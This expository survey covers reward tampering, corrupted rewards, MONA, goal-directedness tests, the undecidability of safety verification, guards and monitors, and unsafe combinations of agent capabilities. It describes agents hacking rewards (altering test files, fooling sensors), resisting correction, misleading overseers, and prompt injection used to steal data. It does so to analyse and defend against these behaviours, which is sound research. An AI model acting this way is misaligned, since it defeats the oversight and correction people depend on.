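*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the diagrams to two ways an agent can get reward without doing its task. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that calculates the reward, or the feedback that people use to update that program. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program intact but feeds it misleading information. For example, a self-driving car might find a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

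Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

where a and b are each +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so a should be +1 and b should be −1. By mistake, the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip either number itself by stepping on a special tile. An optimal agent of the ordinary kind sets both to +1 and collects everything.

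The diagram shows a path from the agent's action through the future reward function to future reward. One way to cut it is *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite their own code. An ordinary agent maximises the sum over future steps t of

R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at step t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. At step k, the modified agent maximises the sum of

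R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

so it scores every future state with the reward function it has now. Making tomorrow's reward function more generous no longer raises its score.

But if the reward function does change, the agent's later actions will optimise the new one. Designers have to choose whether the agent takes this into account when it plans. An agent that does is the realistic agent of 2016 in a new setting. It has a reason to protect its current reward function, so it walks around the user to avoid correction and collects rocks. An agent can instead plan as if its current reward function will guide all its future actions. It then has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

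Everitt and colleagues also analyse agents that try to learn what the user intended. A *direct learner* treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it, as in Russell's assistance games. A *counterfactual* agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that function.

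| Design | Behaviour in the example | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything | Ignores the intended task |
| Current reward function, anticipates changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Resists correction |
| Current reward function, ignores future changes | Accepts correction and collects diamonds | Leaves its reward function open to accidents; may have to undo its own work |
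| Direct learner | Goes to the user early, then collects diamonds | May press people for information; may dismiss a valid correction if its model of the user is wrong |
| Counterfactual agent | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | May ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy |

The learning agents can plan ahead for several possible reward functions, which may make them more careful about damage that the reward function they later learn would penalise. Everitt and colleagues suggest keeping this advantage while making the agent open to correction, by building a learner that ignores possible future changes to its own learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then replace that process without the agent resisting.

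The proofs for current-reward-function agents also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force. For agents that anticipate changes to the reward function, the proofs further assume that it carries no information about how the world works. These conditions can fail in practice. For example, if other agents can read the reward function, an agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.

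None of these methods prevents input tampering, which leaves the reward function unchanged. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can tape a picture of a diamond to its camera lens. The reward function then counts diamonds that do not exist. One remedy bases the reward on the full history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function that rewards only following that policy solves the problem. However, anyone who could write that function could program the policy directly.

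Hibbard proposes applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest camera image. An agent that must predict what it will see after the picture is removed from its camera has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. If it also ignores future changes to the model that produces its beliefs, it has no reason to corrupt that model. The reward function must still interpret those beliefs correctly, which for a neural network means interpreting its internal state. Otherwise the agent can collect reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

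### When nobody can tell which rewards are false

A software bug or a faulty sensor can also make rewards wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward in each state from the reward the agent observes there. It measures an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than one that knows which world it is in.

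Their first theorem shows that if rewards can be wrong in any way, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy, so no learning method helps much. To prove it, they pair each world with a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, but corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so it cannot do well in both.

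In one of Everitt's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The reward it observes for baking cakes might be false too, and the robot can't tell from the observed rewards alone which ones are false.

Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself prevent large losses. Even in an environment where the agent can move freely and high rewards are common, an agent can lose 1 − 1/n of true reward per step in the long run if two of n risky states are corrupt. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. This holds for an agent that maximises observed reward and, more surprisingly, for one that knows rewards may be corrupt and tries to infer the true ones.

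The agent does much better if it can learn about a state's reward from other states. If at most q states give corrupt readings and the agent can check each state's reward from more than 2q states, a majority vote gives the true reward. Three states are therefore enough when one may be corrupt. A single state also suffices if designers have made it safe. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent with this kind of feedback can learn the true rewards in finite expected time, and that its average regret per step then tends to zero. Assistance games provide such feedback, but Everitt and colleagues considered human evaluations and stories about human values safer sources. They also found that some randomness in the agent's choices can help when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

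The theorem implies that every proof about tampering has to assume that some part of the reward process, or some source of data about it, is reliable, because an agent cannot establish this from its rewards alone.

### An absent incentive is not an absent action

Even an optimal agent can change a variable that it has no incentive to control. Suppose that, in the redesigned recommender, an angry post has the highest predicted clicks for the original user. The system shows it, and the user becomes angrier. The theorem still holds, because the change in the user did not increase the system's reward. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude such side effects from their definition of an incentive. The absence of an incentive therefore does not prove the safety property "the system never makes the user's opinions more extreme", which a trace can still violate.

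The theorems also assume that the agent is optimal. The 2016 paper defends this by describing perfect rationality as a limit that increasingly intelligent agents approach. However, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that being close to the limit may not be enough. They considered a realistic agent that sometimes settles for an action worth up to ε less than the best one. After t steps of possible self-modification, its worst-case loss can grow as

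ε / γᵗ⁻¹

until it reaches the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this expression is about 0.1 after 23 steps, about 1 after 45, and reaches the maximum of 10 after 67. (The exact bound may differ by a constant factor.) Discounting causes the growth. A loss of 1 that lies 44 steps ahead is worth only about 0.01 today, so the agent can accept a self-modification that causes it and still stay within its permitted error.

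Mistaken knowledge does not compound in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, the corresponding bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that real agents may deteriorate far more slowly or not at all, but a formal guarantee has to cover the worst case.

The diagram must also be right. Suppose engineers retrain the recommender's click model every week on recent clicks. Today's posts change the user's opinions, those opinions change next week's clicks, and the clicks change the model that will calculate future rewards. If the agent plans over several weeks, the path from posts through opinions to utility returns, even though the code that chooses posts hasn't changed. *Agent Incentives* says that designers often know the relevant arrows because they follow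 from their own design choices. This is reasonable for the reward program, but less so for a post's effect on a person. The reward-tampering paper adds that its assumptions would be easy to overlook without a careful causal model, and that knowing them at least lets designers judge each case.

For trained models, the hardest assumption to check is that the agent pursues the objective in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues say their tampering analysis concerns "solely" outer alignment, which is whether the training process rewards the right thing. Inner alignment is the separate problem of whether the resulting network adopts the rewarded goal. Good behaviour is weak evidence that it has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a capable model with a different goal may behave well because doing so serves that goal.

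In *Incentives from a Causal Perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue that incentives capture some of the main influences on an agent's behaviour, though they do not claim to predict everything it will do. They also argue that researchers can study incentives without fully understanding the system's internals. The approach can therefore help researchers compare designs before anyone builds them.

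Experiments on language models give this view some support. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested whether agents would break a rule when doing so helped them finish a task. Violations were rare. Making it more useful or indispensable to break the rule increased violations more than raising the stakes of the task did, as one would expect if incentives matter. The study found no direct evidence that the models were planning against their users.

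*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that incentives had little effect when prompts only stated an objective the model already had, such as how its performance would be measured, but had more effect when they changed the task's actual payoffs. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction in theory. An incentive that does not enter the agent's decision problem cannot change its behaviour, however designers describe it. A diagram drawn from a system prompt may therefore show a utility node that the model does not act on.

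### Work on trained models since 2024

The most direct use of the theory in training is *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can learn to act now in ways that bring it undeserved reward later. A coding agent might alter a test file so that its faulty program later passes. Under MONA, the reward for each action is only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful the overseer expects the action to be in the long run. The later test result therefore does not add to the reward for altering the file.

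The accompanying theorem uses the control incentives from *Agent Incentives*. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on the current state and reward and on all later ones. A MONA agent has one only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, a report from Google DeepMind's safety team, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say that this removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacks, even those the overseer could not detect. The agent can still pursue long plans, as long as the overseer recognises their benefits. It also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, as *MONA* acknowledges.

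Other work tests the assumption that a model uses its abilities to pursue its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's actual score on a task with the score it could reach by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, a model's measuring skill would allow one of 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower that skill allows.

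In the experiments, models built towers from three to five virtual blocks whose heights they could measure only with random error. The researchers first tested the component skills separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate one block's height. They then simulated how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task. Most of the eight models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and urging them in the prompt to try harder helped only somewhat. The scores are weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026, because all eight models date from early 2025 or before and the researchers left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

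Theorems about optimal agents do not strictly apply to agents with low goal-directedness, but low goal-directedness is not necessarily bad for safety. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles forbid an agent from pursuing its goal by every available means, and that many of the dangers the tampering work addresses arise only if an agent is excessively goal-directed.

Researchers are also trying to find out which goals and beliefs a trained model has. A 2024 paper listed by the Causal Incentives Working Group, to which Everitt belongs, defines intention in causal terms and links it to behaviour that experimenters can test in language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from a project carried out partly at OpenAI, presents a test for reward-seeking. Shah and Farquhar say their team has proved that any generally competent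 agent must learn an internal model of its surroundings, and that experimenters can recover this model from the agent's behaviour without assuming that the agent is highly rational. They hope to turn these results into practical tools for inferring an agent's beliefs and goals from experiments.

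## When a checking procedure can exist

The theorems of Russell, Everitt and their co-authors describe agents by their objectives. A company that wants a proof about its own payment agent has to check a program, which requires a verifier. For the design with four states, five short checks were enough. But a short proof shows that no general verifier can take the text of any program and always report correctly, in finite time, whether the program will ever pay without approval. Because no such procedure exists, the question is called undecidable.

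The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure answers this correctly for every program. Suppose a procedure H did. Then a program G could read the text of any program and use H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. G is written to loop forever if H returns yes and to stop if H returns no. When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H returned, so H is wrong about G and cannot exist.

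Now suppose somebody had the general payment verifier. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, they could write this new program:

1. Run P on x internally, with no access to the outside world.
2. Pay an invoice that nobody has approved.

The new program reaches the second line, and so breaks the payment rule, exactly when P halts on x. By checking the new program, the verifier would therefore determine whether P halts on x. Since this works for every P and x, the verifier would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other forbidden action.

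### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from single actions to almost everything a program does. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. Suppose a silent program, which never does anything visible, lacks the property and another program Q has it. The program "run P on x, then behave like Q" behaves like Q if P halts on x and like the silent program if it does not, so a verifier for the property would again solve the halting problem. (If the silent program has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.) The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are usually easy to check.

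Rice's original theorem concerns the results that programs return. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version for sequences of actions. This version suits agents better, because a program can do harm without ever returning a result.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting argument to AI. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary computation and harms people once it finishes. Deciding whether this program does harm requires deciding whether the computation halts, which no procedure can do for every program and input. To extend this result to a superintelligent machine, they assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that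 schedule trains. But they argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change cannot be restricted in this way, so any check on it will have a nonzero error rate.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

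The reply is right about the logic, but its last suggestion doesn't fit many current agents, which write and run code in general-purpose languages. For those agents, Alfonseca's assumption is close to true, at least until memory or time runs out. Whether they can still be contained depends on what the rule forbids and where it is checked.

### What evidence can confirm

A verifier has two possible verdicts, and one can be much harder to reach than the other. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies verifiers that must back each verdict with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. The search for a certificate has no time limit. A class of programs is "confirmable" if some such verifier eventually accepts every program in the class and never accepts any other.

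| Rule | Are all violations confirmable? | Is all compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If an agent is banned from taking an action, a record of its run up to that action certifies a violation. This is Alpern and Schneider's point that a finite trace can show that a safety property has been violated. If compliance always had a certificate too, a verifier could search for both kinds at once and would always find one, so the question would be decidable after all.

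Confidentiality is harder to check. Suppose a program publishes a number when it holds the first secret, and has so far published nothing when it holds the second. If the second run has stopped for good, the program leaks information, but the run may only be slow, and an observer in Pérez-Acle's model cannot tell the difference. Matching outputs don't prove compliance either, since the next output may differ. Observation also can't establish whether a program breaks or follows the rule about answering requests, because a late answer may still come and the next request may go unanswered.

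All these cases follow from one criterion. Evidence can confirm that programs belong to a class only if, for each program in the class, a finite record of its visible behaviour is enough to show that it belongs, whatever it does later. Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require something the program visibly does. For example, they can replace "never pay before approval", which lacks this form, with "record a signed approval before the first payment". The new rule is weaker because it covers only the first payment.

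Many safe programs have certificates, but every sound verifier misses some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. The program uses a description of its own text to search for a certificate that the verifier would accept as proof of the program's safety, and takes the forbidden action if it finds one. If the verifier is sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and never takes the forbidden action. It is therefore safe, but the verifier can never approve it. Engineers could add this program by hand to the verifier's list of approved programs, but the new verifier would miss another safe program. The constructed program is longer than the verifier by only a fixed amount, which was about 940 characters in Pérez-Acle's demonstration with four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters.

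### What a time limit buys

Real systems usually stop a program after some number of steps T. This makes the question decidable, because the verifier can run the program for T steps and check the result. A verifier might be able to answer sooner by analysing the code instead.

Pérez-Acle proved that no verifier can do this for every program and always be right. The proof uses a program that runs the verifier on the program's own text, then takes the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". If the verdict arrives well before the limit, the program has time to make it wrong. A verifier that is always right must therefore take about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another. In the worst case, checking in advance takes about as much computation as running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment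 that blocks the forbidden action.

Pérez-Acle tested eight verifiers, each against a program written to defeat it, with step limits from 8 to 1,024. Only the verifier that ran the program for the whole limit was right, and it was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched its text for the forbidden instruction.

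Random programs are far easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, with between 4 and 24 instructions each, and about 1.6% were unsafe. A test of eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30% of those with 24. A test of 128 steps missed none at any length, among the programs that Pérez-Acle could establish as safe or unsafe. These programs are nothing like a real agent's software, so the rates do not carry over, but they show that the theorem's hard cases can be rare when nobody is trying to produce them.

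### Guards and monitors

Many deployed systems check a language model's output before anyone uses it. Amer and colleagues call such a checker a guard, and call it exact if it blocks every output that a given rule forbids and passes all others. They proved that if the model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable.

If a procedure decides the rule, a guard can run it. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, we can decide whether a string breaks the rule by searching for a prompt that can produce the string and checking whether the guard blocks it.

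If the rule is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, engineers could correct them with a list of exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the rule. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but bans on false statements of arithmetic and on programs that would take a harmful action when run are undecidable.

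The theorem concerns how many strings a guard gets wrong and sets no minimum on its average error. For any probability distribution over outputs, Amer and colleagues describe a guard that passes the permitted strings from a large finite set of likely outputs and blocks everything else. It blocks every forbidden output, and the chance that it also blocks a permitted one can be made as small as one likes. Such a guard always exists, but for an undecidable rule no single method can construct it in every case. A low average error also gives little assurance when an attacker chooses the prompts.

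Amer and colleagues proved a matching result for monitors, which check actions during a run. An exact monitor exists if and only if a procedure can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. This is trivial for a list of harmful actions, because the monitor only has to check whether the next action is on the list. A ban on those actions is therefore easy to enforce while a program runs, even though no guard can enforce it exactly by reading the program's text.

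This is the best answer to the containment argument. A payment agent can run any code, and as long as all payments go through a monitor, none goes out without a recorded approval. But this works only if the rule names actions the monitor can observe, such as system calls, and "harm" is not one of them. If the agent emails a program to another computer, sending it is an ordinary action, and the harm depends on what the program does there. A monitor that must decide whether the program is harmful before it is sent faces the same undecidable question as a guard, although a second monitor on the receiving computer could still stop the harmful action.

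### Conditions that make checking possible

Engineers can escape the undecidability results in several ways, and each has a price.

If the agent and its world model have finitely many states, a search can visit them all, as it did for the payment agent. But a system with m bits of memory can have 2ᵐ states, and Pérez-Acle's time-limit theorem implies that an always-correct verifier needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some programs with m bits. For 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The verifier also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. For teams of agents that each see only part of the state, verification can be undecidable even when there are finitely many states.

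A procedure can also check a limited number of steps, but the result doesn't cover what happens later. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared. The program passed every test, up to a million steps. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001. Some platforms limit the program itself. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs its users' programs, limits the computation in each transaction, so no steps run beyond that limit.

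Restricted programming languages offer a third route. If an upper limit on a program's running time can always be worked out from its text, a verifier can run the program on any given input and see what it does. A language whose loops all repeat a fixed number of times has this property, but it cannot express a search that continues until it succeeds. Amer and colleagues add that the restriction must limit what programs can compute, so a rule about formatting would not help.

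A monitor can enforce a rule on an agent's actions without predicting them, but it must observe every relevant action, be able to stop it, and run for as long as the agent does. It can only prevent violations of safety properties, so it cannot make a stalled agent pay an invoice.

Finally, a verifier may reject some safe programs. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks small extension programs before the kernel runs them, accepts those it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Pérez-Acle argues that this is enough if the verifier accepts every program its users need. The share of safe programs rejected varies a great deal. Among all possible three-state models in one of the experiments, the crudest check, which accepts only models with no forbidden action anywhere, accepted 72% of the safe ones. With five states, it accepted 47%. The same check would be useless for a payment agent,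 because the agent has to contain a payment instruction.

### Machines that always halt

One might avoid the undecidability caused by the halting problem by banning programs that can run forever. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems be designed so that they are guaranteed to stop. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), states that this guarantee would make other behavioural properties decidable too.

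A simple program shows that it would not. Take any program P and input x, and write a program that does the following with each whole number n it receives:

1. Run P on x for n steps.
2. If P has halted by then, output X. Otherwise output "fine".

This program always halts, since it runs P for only n steps. If P never halts on x, the program outputs "fine" for every n. If P halts after, say, 5,000 steps, the program outputs X for every n from 5,000 upwards. A verifier that could decide whether the program ever outputs X would therefore solve the halting problem. For machines that always halt, one can decide whether a machine outputs X on a given input by running it, but whether it ever outputs X is undecidable when there are infinitely many inputs.

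The detailed example in the 2025 paper avoids this problem because it also fixes the size of the input. A neural network that always takes L bits has only 2ᴸ possible inputs, so a verifier can try them all, though Melo and colleagues accept that this is usually impractical. They suggest attaching a "judge", a program that checks each output and replaces a bad one with a harmless one. This guard guarantees that every output passes the judge, but somebody still has to write a judge that captures what people want.

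They also point out that an agent can run forever by repeatedly calling a model that always halts. They propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. A judge that checks one output at a time also gives no guarantee about the whole loop, because it cannot detect actions taken in the wrong order.

### Neural agents in an environment

An agent whose policy is a neural network raises the same questions in another form. The network does a fixed amount of computation per decision, but its actions change the environment, which then supplies the next input.

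In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The environment's state is a list of real numbers updated by simple piecewise-linear formulas. They proved that no procedure can decide, for all such systems, whether the system will eventually reach a given condition. This holds even if nothing in the environment is random or uncertain.

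The proof turns this loop into a general-purpose computer. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time. Akintunde and colleagues store the symbols to the left of the head as the digits of one real number and those to the right as the digits of another. If the right-hand number is 0.212, the next symbol is 2. To move the head right, the system multiplies this number by 10 and subtracts 2, which leaves 0.12, and adds the symbol it has just written to the front of the other number's digits. Small ReLU networks can do this arithmetic. In one version of the proof, the environment does the computing while the agent's network outputs a constant. In another, the network does the computing and the environment copies its output.

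The construction needs unlimited running time and numbers with unlimited digits. An ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, so a real computer could store only a short tape this way.

The question becomes decidable when the number of steps is fixed. The verifier writes the network, the environment and the negation of the requirement as a set of linear constraints, with a 0-or-1 variable recording whether each ReLU unit is active. Any solution gives a trace that violates the requirement, and if there is no solution, the agent meets the requirement for that number of steps. For bans the problem is coNP-complete, meaning that a proposed violation can be checked quickly, but no known method quickly rules out violations in every case. Akintunde and colleagues also allow richer requirements, such as "whatever happens next, some continuation reaches the goal", which can be harder to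 check.

In one experiment, an agent with 64 hidden units crossed a slippery three-by-three grid with two holes, where each move could branch into three outcomes. The software proved that the agent avoided the holes for up to ten steps. The faster of the two approaches took 10 seconds for eight steps, 33 for nine and 111 for ten, roughly tripling with each step. The other, which puts all the branches into a single problem, took 58 minutes for eight steps and hit the one-hour limit at nine.

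This grid has only nine squares, so one could also run the network once on each square and search the resulting nine-state graph. That would settle the question for any number of steps in well under a second. The constraint method is meant for systems whose states are real-valued and so can't be listed, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance system in their other experiment.

An earlier paper, *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018), shows that a short check can find an error in an agent that has to keep a pendulum upright. In the first test, the pendulum leaned to the left and was already falling that way, and the software found a case in which the agent pushed it slightly further left. The mirror-image test on the right found no such error, so the agent had learned to treat the two sides differently. Checking one step took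 about 0.05 seconds, and checking eight took between 77 and 150 seconds. The proofs covered a model in which small neural networks approximated the sine and cosine functions, and the approximation errors matter more as the number of steps grows.

To check runs of any length, the 2018 procedure adds steps until no new states appear. Its answer is then correct, but it may never reach that point. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extended this line of work to several agents with memory and to requirements without a time limit. No such method can always finish with the right answer for systems as general as those in the 2021 theorem.

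### One call to a language model

A single call to a language model is finite. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reads at most 100,000 of them. The number of different full-length inputs is

50,000^100,000 ≈ 10^470,000

and shorter inputs add almost nothing to this total. If the program always picks the most probable next token, the question "does any input make the model output X next?" is decidable, because a verifier could try every input. A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ inputs per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶. (If the program picks tokens at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, nearly every token has some small chance of appearing, and an absolute ban on X usually fails at once.)

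The constraint method checks whole regions of inputs together instead of trying inputs one by one, much as the proof for the payment agent covered all its traces with five checks. But the networks in those experiments had a few dozen or a few hundred units, while language models have billions of weights. Decidability alone does not show whether a useful proof exists at that size.

An agent makes many calls and keeps notes between them. If it can write to a one-gigabyte disk, the disk alone has about 10^2,400,000,000 possible states, which is still a finite number. Only an idealised agent with unlimited storage can run every possible computation. Amer and colleagues warn that even the ability to run every computation does not show that the agent can produce every string, which their theorem about guards requires.

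### What follows for one particular agent

An undecidability theorem is always about an infinite family of programs. For one fixed program and one yes-or-no question, a correct procedure exists, because either always printing "yes" or always printing "no" is correct. The practical problem is to prove which. That can be easy, as it was for the payment agent, or as hard as settling Goldbach's conjecture. Rice's theorem does not establish how hard it is for a given agent.

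How hard a program is to verify depends a great deal on who writes it. Someone who knows the verifier and wants to defeat it can write a program that will never pass. A developer who wants the program to pass can choose a structure that makes the proof easy, and proof-carrying code makes this the supplier's job. Training is not designed to make a network either easy or impossible to verify. The difficulty of proving something about a trained network therefore comes mostly from its size and from how little anyone understands its weights, and has little to do with the halting problem.

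In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) disputes the idea that finiteness helps. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical sentences true in every finite structure. The proof again encodes the halting problem. For any program P, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of P, and some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when P halts. A halting run can have any length, so checking structures up to any fixed size is not enough. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no procedure can certify, for every rule, whether it holds on all possible finite hardware.

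This does not apply to a given finite system. The paper acknowledges that exhaustive search decides any fixed finite structure, but argues that an advanced AI may modify itself, so a certificate for its current configuration does not cover later ones. If the AI modifies itself within the fixed memory of one computer, however, all its later versions are already among that computer's states, and a search of those states covers them. The objection holds only if the system can keep acquiring memory without limit.

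Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even one finite system can be intractable, because some rules in a sufficiently rich logic are PSPACE-hard to check. If, as most experts believe, PSPACE contains problems that no fast algorithm solves, then no fast method works for all such rules. Gumbau Mezquita claims further that no sub-exponential method exists, but this does not follow from that assumption. The warning is reasonable for the worst case, but a developer needs a proof for only one system and one rule, and may choose both so that the proof is feasible.

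| Condition | Is the question decidable? | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any program, any number of steps | No | A search can confirm every violation of a ban, but no sound verifier approves every safe program |
| Finitely many states | Yes, for one agent | Up to 2ᵐ states for m bits of memory |
| First T steps only | Yes | About T steps in the worst case, with no guarantee afterwards |
| Language that reveals a time limit, one given input | Yes | The language cannot express open-ended searches |
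| Program always halts, unlimited inputs | No, for "never outputs X on any input" | Each single input is checkable by running the program |
| Program always halts, inputs of L bits | Yes | Up to 2ᴸ runs if the verifier tries every input |
| Neural agent with real-valued states, any number of steps | No | Some methods give correct answers but may never finish |
| The same agent, k steps | Yes | coNP-complete for bans; time tripled with each step in one experiment |
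| Ban on listed actions, enforced by a monitor | Yes | The monitor must see every action and be able to stop it |
| Verifier may reject safe programs | The general question stays undecidable, but the verifier can always finish | Some safe and useful programs fail the check |
| One language-model call, 50,000 possible tokens, context of 100,000 | Yes | About 10^470,000 inputs if the verifier tries every one |
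| One rule across all finite systems | No, for rules in general | Exhaustive search still decides each single system |

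## Why safe agents do not add up to a safe system

Suppose a company has proved a rule about its payment agent and then connects it to an agent from another supplier, which also comes with a proof. The pair can still break a rule that each agent keeps when it works alone. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, models such cases with a list of capabilities and rules of the form "whoever has all of these also gets that". His minimal example has one rule:

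u₁ and u₂ → f

Suppose one agent has the ability u₁, another has the ability u₂, and the ability f is forbidden. For instance, u₁ could be the ability to change the account number in a supplier's record, u₂ the ability to release payments to suppliers on record, and f the ability to send the company's money to an account of one's choice. Neither agent has f alone, but the two have it together.

### Working out what a team can reach

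The closure of a set of capabilities is everything that the set leads to under the rules. To compute it, we apply every rule whose preconditions are all present, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. A team is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Here is a slightly longer example with two rules:

- Database login → change account numbers
- Change account numbers and release payments → pay any account (forbidden)

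| Round | First agent alone | Second agent alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Database login | Release payments | Database login, release payments |
| 1 | Adds "change account numbers" | Nothing new | Adds "change account numbers" |
| 2 | Nothing new | Nothing new | Adds "pay any account" |

Safe agents can form an unsafe system because some rules have more than one precondition. If every rule had just one, each new capability would trace back to a single starting capability, and the agent that held that starting capability could have gained the new one alone.

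Checking agents in pairs is not enough either, because a rule can have three preconditions. *Unsafe Only in Combination* studies language-model agents that read untrusted text, hold private data and can send data out. An attacker who plants instructions in the text needs all three capabilities to steal the data. In tests on three sets of tasks, the paper's filter, which looks for such combinations, reduced the attack success rate from 27% without a defence to 1.2%.

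Computing a closure takes on the order of n + mk steps for n capabilities and m rules with at most k preconditions each, or about 51,000 steps for 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules with five preconditions. Anyone who has the full list of capabilities and rules can therefore check a whole team quickly, but checking each agent separately can't replace that check.

An unsafe set of capabilities is *minimal* if removing any one of them would make it safe. We can check this for a set of ten capabilities with eleven fast calculations, by computing the closure of the full set and then of the ten sets that leave one capability out. Spera mistakenly states that the problem is coNP-complete, which would make it intractable in the worst case if, as most experts believe, P differs from NP.

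In the same model, it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given capability can be added to every safe team without making any of them unsafe. It can be exactly when the capability belongs to no minimal unsafe set. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) reports an earlier proof that, for rules of this form, deciding whether an item belongs to some minimal set is NP-complete. So a company can quickly check a new tool against its current team, but no known method quickly certifies the tool for every team it might assemble later.

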